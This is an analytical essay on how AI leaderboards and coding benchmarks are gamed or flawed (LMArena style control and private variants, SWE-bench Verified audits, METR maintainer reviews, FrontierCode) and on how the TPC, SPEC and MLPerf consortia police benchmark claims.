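LMSYS compares the lengths of two replies by dividing their difference by their sum and then normalizing the result. Before normalization, the result is 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40 tokens.

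Length had the largest weight, 0.249. The other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. If the normalization divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer gains the equivalent of about 43 rating points, nearly the gap between first and fifth place in April 2025. This raises its chance of beating an otherwise equal reply from 50% to 56%.

The next table gives some models' ranks under four versions of the calculation. Models could share a rank.

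| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell the most. Claude 3 Opus rose eight places with the formatting adjustment but only two with the length adjustment, so which features the maintainers adjust for can matter as much as whether they adjust at all. LMSYS wrote that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and moved up only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

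LMSYS chose this rule after seeing a ranking it thought looked wrong, which would normally be suspicious. But the group published the code and data, kept the old ranking beside the new one, and had no obvious interest in helping Anthropic. OpenAI's best model also stayed first throughout.

The statistical objection is stronger. Votes can show that longer replies win more often, but not that length is the reason. If a reply is long because it explains each step of a calculation, the adjustment can take away credit for that useful explanation. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

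### The Maverick that Meta didn't release

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that a version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena. That version differed from the Maverick people could download, and the only hint of this on the leaderboard was its name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

On April 8, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site released more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version and promised to tighten its policy.

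In a podcast interview that Willison also quotes, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version that could be "way at the top". The released model had no such tuning and ranked "further down". He took this as a reason to be careful with benchmarks, although Meta had just used Chatbot Arena in a launch.

The votes were probably genuine. *Arena-Rank*, which introduces LMArena's ranking software, includes sample results from votes released that July. In those results, the experimental Maverick still came ninth without any style adjustment, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. People did like its replies, but Meta had used their votes to advertise a different model.

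Two weeks after the statement, Arena extended style control to emojis and tone. It had an AI model label the tone of each chatbot's replies and found that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. With the new adjustment, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

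The leaderboard of April 17 still showed style control as a second column. A changelog entry of August 26 makes an exception for the new search leaderboard, which shows that style control had become the default for chat by then. The changelog starts in mid-July and doesn't mention the switch, so LMArena probably made it between April and July. The Llama 4 episode is a likely reason, though LMArena may also have wanted to promote a method it had been testing for months. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a tracker of leaderboard scores, lists style control as the default view for October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place.

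### Twenty-seven variants

At the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised a wider problem with private testing in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 battles between January and March, partly to identify models that appeared under code names. In March alone, just before Llama 4 came out, they counted 27 private models from Meta. Another 16 appeared on the leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. Google had 10 private models in the first three months of the year, and academic laboratories had none.

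A developer could test many variants, release the one with the best score and leave the other scores unpublished. This would raise the published score even if the variants were equally good. Suppose Meta's 27 variants had the same true rating and the site measured each with a standard error of 10 points. A single variant would have about a 2% chance of scoring more than 20 points above its true rating, but the chance that at least one of the 27 would do so is about 46%. On average, the best score would be about 20 points too high.

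A 20-point lead gives a model only a 53% chance of winning a battle, but on the April 17 leaderboard 20 points would have been more than enough to move the fifth-placed model above the second. The advantage grows if the variants really differ. If they come from different training recipes, the developer also learns which recipe voters like best.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, in Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

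Singh and colleagues' second complaint was unequal access to data. A developer whose model runs through its own interface sees every prompt that visitors send to the model. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in 34% of battles, while the highest share for any model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. Private testing widens these gaps. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

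To measure how much Arena data helped, the researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. As its share of the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same data helped little on the other tasks they tried, which suggests that the model had learned what Arena's visitors ask for and like.

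Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study because the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models too rarely. Others came from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions with less to gain.

### What LMArena conceded and disputed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepts some of the criticism. The site promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the site would also label the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

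LMArena's main objection was to the claim that private testing could add 100 points. That number came from a simulation, and LMArena fairly pointed out that its size depended on how much Singh and colleagues had assumed the variants would differ. The paper's figures also conflict. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which implies a typical spread between variants of about 65 points, while another gives about 50 points for 20 variants, which implies a spread of 27.

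LMArena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as fresh votes arrive. This is plausible if the variants are truly equal, since the standard error formula gives about 14 points for the same case. If the site combines fresh votes with the earlier ones, an error of 20 points after 1,200 votes falls to 7.5 after another 2,000.

But new votes correct only the part of a high score that comes from luck. A variant that voters prefer, perhaps for its cheerful tone, will keep its advantage however many people vote. LMArena sees this as the system working, since any lasting gain "has to come from substantial model improvements". It later wrote, in a post about its community, that it is "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit the preferences of millions. LMArena's view is right for a buyer who wants a chatbot people enjoy, but it is less reassuring to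 someone who reads first place as a sign of accuracy or skill.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the 17-point difference between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits such noise by choosing the best of many scores. The 38-point difference between the two larger models is harder to attribute to chance, because it is a little over twice its standard error.

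The dispute over the share of open models was mostly about which models count as open. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and objected to a figure of 8.8%, which left out models with public weights but undisclosed training data, such as Llama. The published paper lists those models separately, at 29.7%, and fully open models at 8.9%. Together they make 38.6%, close to LMArena's total.

LMArena also denied having an "unstated policy" that favored large companies. It said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that anyone could submit variants if the site had capacity, and that it had tested nine variants for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Still, a developer who didn't know they could test many variants could hardly have asked to. LMArena's promise to state this option explicitly suggests that its earlier wording was unclear.

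LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience. It can correct the ratings for that by reweighting the votes, but this doesn't give smaller developers the prompts they never received. How much those prompts help is still in dispute. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so a gain there doesn't prove a gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its scores correlate closely with Arena's, but they didn't enter the retrained models on the site to check.

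LMArena didn't agree to the paper's first demand, that it publish every variant's score. It said it had designed its policy to stop developers from reporting their highest test score, because it publishes only the score of the model they release. Willison (2025) found this response disappointing in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, since a developer can release the variant that scored highest. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model listing how many variants its maker had tried and their scores. This would let readers estimate the bias without limiting anyone's testing.

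### From Berkeley project to company

The site had already moved away from its academic parent in September 2024, when LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said a separate website would give it more independence. On April 17, 2025, nine days after the statement about Meta, the team announced it was starting a company. LMArena said it hadn't fully worked out the business model, but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations to speed up their development. It promised that the leaderboard would never be biased towards any developer.

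In May 2025, LMArena raised $100 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm. One investor, Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, called the record of votes "one of the most valuable data assets in AI" and said leading laboratories relied on it to improve their products. The company began selling evaluations that September. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026, and by June its revenue was reportedly running at $100 million a year.

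Arena's *FAQ* lists its customers as enterprises, model laboratories and developers, so some of the companies it ranks also pay it. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an analysis for investors, identifies this as a business risk because even the appearance of influence could damage trust in the leaderboard. Arena therefore has a commercial reason to stay neutral. It also has a reason to keep private testing attractive, since developers value the results and visitors enjoy trying unreleased models. By April 2025, before it sold anything, LMArena (2025) had already run more than 300 pre-release evaluations. This suggests that adoption pressure explains the origin of private testing better than revenue does, although revenue may now make the practice harder to restrict.

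### The rules in 2026

Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private variants "subject to our system's constraints". It sets no maximum and doesn't require anyone to disclose how many variants a developer tested. Arena shares a variant's results privately with the developer once the variant has at least 1,000 votes, and also gives developers conversation data to help them improve their models. At 1,000 votes the standard error is about 11 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally strong variants would score about 22 points too high.

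The policy does more to prevent another case like Maverick. A developer who wants a launch-day score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. The April text also lets a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, when Arena tests a public model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be a newer version of the policy, omits that permission.

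Arena introduced the provisional label in September 2025, calling it "preliminary". The label covers any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, which is broader than the original promise, but the threshold is now "enough fresh votes" instead of 2,000. Arena also keeps the promised public list of retired models.

Arena still uses the style-control method to correct other biases. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Visitors in these battles favored the reply on the left, and also favored models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each effect to the calculation and explained both in its changelog.

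Outsiders can check less of the ranking than LMArena once promised. In its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the company said it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1 of that year, so that anyone could reproduce it. In its 2026 policy, it promises only "a fraction" of the data. The company had stopped maintaining the earlier public version of its ranking code, but the code is now public again.

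Neither version of the 2026 policy has a rule on conflicts of interest. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the developer of the first-place model is a paying customer, how many variants the developer tested or what the other variants scored.

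## Passing tests or being fit to merge: SWE-bench and its successors

Arena's votes show which replies people like, but not which are correct. Coding benchmarks have had the opposite problem, because a computer can check whether a program works but not whether a programmer would want to keep the code. The best known is SWE-bench, which researchers from Princeton and Chicago released in 2023. OpenAI curated its most popular version in 2024 and withdrew support for it in 2026. The coding company Cognition has since released an alternative that tests whether a software project would accept a model's code change.

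### All the tests or nothing

Open-source projects collect bug reports and feature requests as "issues". A programmer who resolves an issue submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, and the people who run the project merge it if they approve. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that had resolved an issue, passed review and come with new tests.

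The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. After the model edits the code, the grader runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model resolved the issue. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the model broke anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

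Most tasks have one test of the new behavior and dozens of tests of existing behavior. A model that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated feature scores zero, the same as a model that does nothing. This is strict but sensible, since few teams would ship such a fix.

Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks that were hard for models but easy to verify. Running tests took less work than having programmers read every change, and the projects had already written the tests. The same procedure could also turn other Python projects into new tasks. These features made SWE-bench easy to adopt, but its difficulty was an obstacle. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The researchers therefore added SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that were more self-contained, "to encourage adoption". By their own account, then, the wish for adoption influenced their choice of tasks, but it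 did not change the scoring rule.

### OpenAI picks 500 tasks

A test written for one fix can reject other good ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model had to make the function give a warning with the exact wording the project had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

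OpenAI worked with 93 Python programmers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three people labeled each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In all, OpenAI dropped 68.3%. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the long ones as possible, and called the set SWE-bench Verified.

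GPT-4o's best score roughly doubled, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new set, after its developer, OpenAI, removed tasks it considered unfair. OpenAI said its reason was safety, because it used SWE-bench to track how well its models could act autonomously, and a test that understated this ability could hide a risk. It also found that scores had risen among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as they should if the filter removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. Two of SWE-bench's creators took part, and the change helped every company's models.

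OpenAI warned even then that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because they came from public code.

### A launch number and its variants

SWE-bench became one of the benchmarks that AI companies "love to list in their model releases" (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). But its scores also depended on the software that gave code to the model and relayed its edits. With different software, GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, according to OpenAI.

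Developers could also raise the score by using more computing power. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the company reported a standard score of 62.3% and a second of 70.3%. For the second, the model wrote several solutions in parallel, the system discarded those that broke the project's existing tests, and a scoring model picked one of the rest. As with majority voting, a customer could do the same at a higher cost. Publishing both scores was reasonable, but only the lower one was comparable with a rival's score from a single attempt.

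SWE-bench's leaderboard mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts and review them, so its creators added a "Bash Only" ranking in which every model uses the same basic agent. When they updated that ranking in February 2026, Willison welcomed scores that the AI companies hadn't reported themselves.

### Why OpenAI dropped Verified

Four days after Willison's post, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes this to problems with the tests and the models' training data.

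OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For instance, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a solution that uses another name crashes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, one original pull request had fixed three issues, but the task described only one to the model.

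The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated for the whole set. If those 82 tasks were impossible and all the others sound, a model could score at most about 84% without inside knowledge. The best score was already 81%, which left little room to measure progress.

OpenAI found that models already knew some of the tasks. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task description for some of them. GPT-5 could see the real fix and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which made up six points of its score. In its written reasoning on one of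 them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a setting called "edit_only", which the tests required but the task description did not. It had learned about the setting from a later version of the software.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how many points this added overall. Memorized answers raise scores even as overly strict tests lower them, and the two effects interact. A model that remembers the original fix gains most on tests that accept nothing else. A rise in the score could therefore come from memorizing more fixes as easily as from programming better.

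### The same fault in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It has longer tasks from public and private projects but uses the same kind of tests and the same all-or-nothing rule. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

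If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% means that models passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks were easy to pass because their tests covered too little and accepted incomplete fixes, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if models passed all of those, they must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or vague or misleading descriptions. They may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code or memorized them in training. The score is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many of these tasks a model can properly solve.

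Better tests could fix these faults without any change to the scoring rule. OpenAI's audits didn't address whether a change that passes good tests is also good code.

### What project maintainers would accept

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes by five AI models on 95 tasks. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automatic grader. The reviewers decided whether they would merge each change or ask for revisions, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

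The reviewers also judged 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic grader, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

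The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so it could easily be off by seven points, and METR's margins of error don't account for this. Still, the gap appeared in all three projects. It also remained when METR counted a change as a success if the reviewer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, but others were for code that didn't solve the problem or broke something else. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. A benchmark that counts quality could therefore rank models differently from one that only runs tests.

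The Decoder reports that METR also expressed the difference in terms of task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when the automatic grader scored its work, but only on tasks of about eight minutes when the reviewers did. These estimates are rough because most Verified tasks fall in a narrow range of lengths.

METR gave the models only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the change. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. However, the reviewers ignored missing tests, which made the assessment more lenient. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

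METR's results also seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR's reviewers looked at 31 changes that the automatic grader had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found that it had wrongly rejected valid work on only one issue. OpenAI found flawed tests in more than half of the tasks it audited. But METR's sample is small, and OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. The reviewers could also have rejected working code because of its quality, in which case they would have agreed with a strict test for different reasons.

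### Real merges are a poor scoring rule

Software projects accept or reject AI-written code every day, so a benchmark could count those decisions. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and found that projects had merged about 71% of them. OpenAI's Codex had the highest merge rate, 82.6%. The rate was 59.0% for Claude Code, 53.8% for Cognition's Devin and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot.

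People give the agents different work in different projects, so these rates don't show which agent is best. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of changes meant to improve performance, so an agent that mostly edits documentation would look better than one that does harder work. Comparing the agents fairly requires giving them all the same tasks.

Even a benchmark that perfectly predicted which changes get merged would miss some faults. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and compared them with human changes in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. At the time of merging, the changes that would need fixing looked much like the others.

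### Turning a reviewer's judgment into checks

Several new benchmarks try to score what reviewers care about without having a person read every answer. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns reviewers' demands on real pull requests into extra tests. For example, one test might check that a new output format still works with older programs. The benchmark has 303 tasks from 75 projects and reports these tests separately from the ordinary ones, which shows whether a model failed to fix the bug or fixed it in an unacceptable way. The test-writing section of *SWE Atlas* (2026) disables the code that a model's tests are supposed to check, then runs the tests to see whether they fail. A language model also grades the tests against a list of criteria, but only the criteria on how complete the tests are count towards passing.

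*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of Cognition's benchmark, released in June with 150 tasks from 36 projects. More than 20 project maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. They marked each criterion as either a blocker, meaning they would not merge a change that failed it, or a lesser point of quality.

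A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Tests check most aspects of correctness, and a language model judges matters such as readability. Cognition can also have a language model adapt the tests to the submitted code, to avoid rejecting good work over a function's name. This addresses the fault OpenAI found in Verified, but a careless adaptation could let a wrong solution pass.

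Cognition's scores depend heavily on what counts as a blocker, as one of its examples shows. The task is to write a function that prints warnings and to use it everywhere in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but if someone later changed where the function prints, the first line would be separated from the rest. Cognition scores this as zero. OpenAI's auditors objected to tests that enforced details missing from the prompt, while Cognition wants models to infer some of those details from the project's code. Both positions are defensible, because a competent engineer could reasonably be expected to infer some missing details but not others.

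### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) came out on October 27. It uses 55% more projects and larger changes, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place.

Extra blockers lower scores quickly because failing any one of them results in a zero. Suppose a model meets each blocker 90% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all seven blockers 48% of the time, but if there are ten, it meets them all only 35% of the time. For a model that meets each blocker 97% of the time, the figures are 81% and 74%. The gap between the two models grows from 33 to 39 percentage points, although neither model has changed.

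Cognition's results for eight models fit this pattern, with lower scores and wider gaps.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
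| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The share of the model's changes that pass is at least that high, because changes that clear every blocker can still lose points for style. Cognition publishes the pass rate for version 1.1 separately, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, but made the weighted score its headline metric. The pass rate would measure more directly than the score how many changes projects would merge.

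Artificial Analysis adopted FrontierCode 2.0 almost immediately. It runs 132 tasks three times each, and the result makes up 15% of its Intelligence Index, as much as any other test. A ten-point difference on FrontierCode therefore moves the index by 1.5 points, enough to change the order of the leading models.

### Who gained from each change

OpenAI stood to gain if people stopped using Verified. Anthropic's models had led that benchmark for most of its history, as METR notes, and OpenAI had already begun reporting its own results on Pro. A company that trails on a test has more reason to look for flaws in it, and OpenAI published the audit only after the test had been a standard for a year and a half.

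Even so, the technical case for dropping Verified is strong. OpenAI named specific tasks whose tests anyone can inspect, and its evidence of memorized answers included its own models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI also withdrew its support for Pro within months of recommending it, an awkward admission that is hard to explain as marketing. The episode does show how much influence a single developer had. OpenAI selected the tasks, helped make them the standard and then told the industry to stop using them, and no neutral body reviewed those decisions.

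Cognition has a more direct conflict of interest. It sells Devin, trains its own models and keeps FrontierCode's tasks private. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, less than a point behind Claude Fable 5.1 at a 64% lower cost. Further down, it reports that SWE-2 scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, compared with Fable's 55.8%.

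SWE-2's score then fell by more than half on version 2.0, and its rank among the eight models in the table dropped from third to sixth. A company writing the rules to favor its own model would be unlikely to have published that result. There is also little sign that Cognition trained SWE-2 narrowly for version 1.1. SWE-2 is Kimi K3 with further training, and it led Kimi K3 by about six points on both versions.

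Anthropic's models rank first on FrontierCode, and Cognition's Devin uses them. In July 2026, a month after the first FrontierCode post, one of its authors, Silas Alberti, appeared in a customer story on Anthropic's site. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5 was the first model Alberti would trust to run overnight. But Cognition also competes with Anthropic in selling coding agents, and METR's reviewers, who had no such tie to Anthropic, had already found that its models wrote better code than GPT-5.

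Cognition gains more from low scores than from any particular winner. When it introduced version 2.0, it said that agentic software engineering was "far from solved" and stressed that the top model scored only 45%. A hard benchmark stays useful for longer and suits a company that sells help with the parts models still get wrong. The maintainers' work on the criteria is a good reason to take the low scores seriously, and Artificial Analysis can check the scores by running the models itself. But no one outside Cognition, including Artificial Analysis, can easily check whether every blocker deserves a zero, because the tasks are private.

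## Industry consortia that police benchmark claims: TPC, SPEC and MLPerf

No neutral body reviewed OpenAI's decisions to promote SWE-bench Verified and later abandon it. Database vendors in the 1980s also had no neutral body to review their claims, and their advertised scores became so unreliable that eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988. Similar consortia now set rules for claims about processors and machine-learning hardware.

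### The war over DebitCredit

The benchmark behind the dispute, DebitCredit, was based on the workload of a system that a bank planned in 1973. The bank wanted to put 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts online and handle 100 transactions per second at peak. One supplier bid $5 million and another $25 million, or $50,000 and $250,000 for each transaction per second. Jim Gray, a database researcher at Tandem Computers, later created the benchmark and published it on April Fools' Day 1985 under the name "Anon et al", partly to protect the contributors who had supplied results.

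*A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* (Anon et al., 1985) scores a system by the most deposits and withdrawals it can process per second (tps) for a simulated bank while finishing 95% of them in under a second. A vendor claiming 1,000 tps must simulate ten times as many accounts as one claiming 100, so it can't shrink the database until it fits in memory. The paper also divides the system's five-year price by its tps. Of the five unnamed systems in its results, the fastest reached 400 tps at $40,000 per tps, and the slowest reached 1 tps at $400,000.

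The paper also contained two tests of sorting and scanning a file, but vendors mostly ignored them. DeWitt and Levine's *Not just correct, but correct and fast* blames marketing, since a single transactions-per-second figure was easier to sell, much like a car's mileage rating.

Vendors also often deleted key requirements of DebitCredit to raise their scores, according to *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998). Others quoted TP1, an IBM test that left out the network and the pauses of human users. Anon et al. had already noted that typical customers reported three to five times the advertised cost and a small fraction of the advertised speed. Outsiders couldn't easily publish corrections, because every major database vendor except IBM had added a "no benchmarking" clause to its license after an earlier academic benchmark embarrassed some of them.

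In August 1988, Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, persuaded the eight companies to form the council.

### Price, disclosure and challenges

The council's first benchmark, TPC-A, appeared in November 1989. It was based on DebitCredit but loosened some limits. Only 90% of transactions had to finish on time, and the time limit was two seconds instead of one. Other rules became stricter. Vendors had to show that their systems didn't lose or corrupt data, and the price now had to include the terminals.

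Every score also had to come with a price per tps. The highest TPC-A result was 3,692 tps at $4,873 per tps, which works out to about $18 million for the system. According to TPC's tribute to Gray, every benchmark the council has issued since has included a price-performance figure.

The same tribute traces two more rules, the full disclosure report and the independent audit, to a demonstration Gray ran at Tandem in 1987, which included both. Silicon Graphics' *TPC Benchmark A Full Disclosure*, for example, includes the tuning settings, the source code of the program that simulated the terminals, and price quotations from suppliers. The current rules, in TPC (2024), require enough detail for another member to recreate the result. Competitors may copy the disclosed code and tuning for their own TPC tests, so a company can't keep a clever configuration to itself for long.

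Rivals then check the results. TPC's *Disclosure Requirements* gave member companies sixty days to challenge a result on TPC-D, a test of complex queries. A technical board investigates each challenge, and the full council votes on whether to remove the result. Withdrawing a result early doesn't stop the review. Competitors are good reviewers in one respect, because they know the tricks and gain from exposing them.

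### Oracle's discrete transactions

At first the council only recommended audits. In April 1993, the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option, "discrete transactions", to its database purely to inflate its TPC-A results. Standish said a typical customer wouldn't use the option. Oracle answered that it had followed the specification, and Shanley concedes that Oracle had a point, because no rule covered features built for the test.

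That September, the council wrote a rule banning any "benchmark special", meaning technology whose main purpose is to raise TPC scores "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". By the end of the year, it also decided that a certified auditor must approve every result before publication. The ban took effect in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and had withdrawn all of its results by October.

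The council never ruled on whether Oracle's option was a benchmark special. The new rule still removed the disputed scores, but only 18 months after the accusation, which is a long time in a market where vendors used each new record to win buyers.

### What an advertisement may say

By 1991, several companies were running advertising campaigns that claimed far more than their TPC results showed, a practice the industry called "benchmarketing". The council responded with fair-use rules, which now require a claim to be truthful and to include enough context for a knowledgeable non-expert to verify it from public information. An advertisement must give a date and a link for each result, in text about as legible as the claim. It can't use estimated scores or compare against a withdrawn result more than 120 days after the withdrawal.

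The fines are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars or more that companies spend on running the tests. The fine for a major violation is $500 to $2,000, or up to $10,000 if the member had another major fair-use violation in the previous four years. The council can also issue a press release about the violation or begin to expel the member, which would probably hurt more than a fine.

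A consortium's public criticism can come months after a claim, though. In June 2020, Nvidia announced that its DGX A100 system had run a TPC data-analysis test 37 times faster than the previous record holder. BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that in January 2021, seven months later, the TPC accused Nvidia of altering the test and failing to submit official results. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working with the TPC to submit official results.

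### SPEC's two scores

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), also founded in 1988, times processors on a set of real programs. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, has many settings, and a vendor can gain speed by choosing different ones for each program. SPEC's processor tests therefore have two scores. The base score, which vendors must report, requires the same settings for every program written in a given language. The optional peak score lets vendors tune each program separately.

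This makes tuning visible without banning it. A buyer who compiles everything the same way can use the base score, and the gap between the two scores shows roughly how much individual tuning adds. Gray's sorting contests similarly had a "Daytona" category for commercial software and an "Indy" category for benchmark specials, as Gray (2005) describes in *A "Measure of Transaction Processing" 20 Years Later*. Specials that would have broken the TPC's rules could compete openly against each other in the Indy category.

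### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf, run by the consortium MLCommons, applies these ideas to AI hardware. It measures how fast a system trains or runs a model, not how good the model is, so an MLPerf record set with a language model reflects the speed of the chips and software used to train or run it.

MLPerf sets quality targets because a system could otherwise easily fake speed by doing the work badly. In training, the clock stops only when the model reaches a required score on a separate test. When a system runs an already trained model, the model's accuracy must stay close to that of a reference version.

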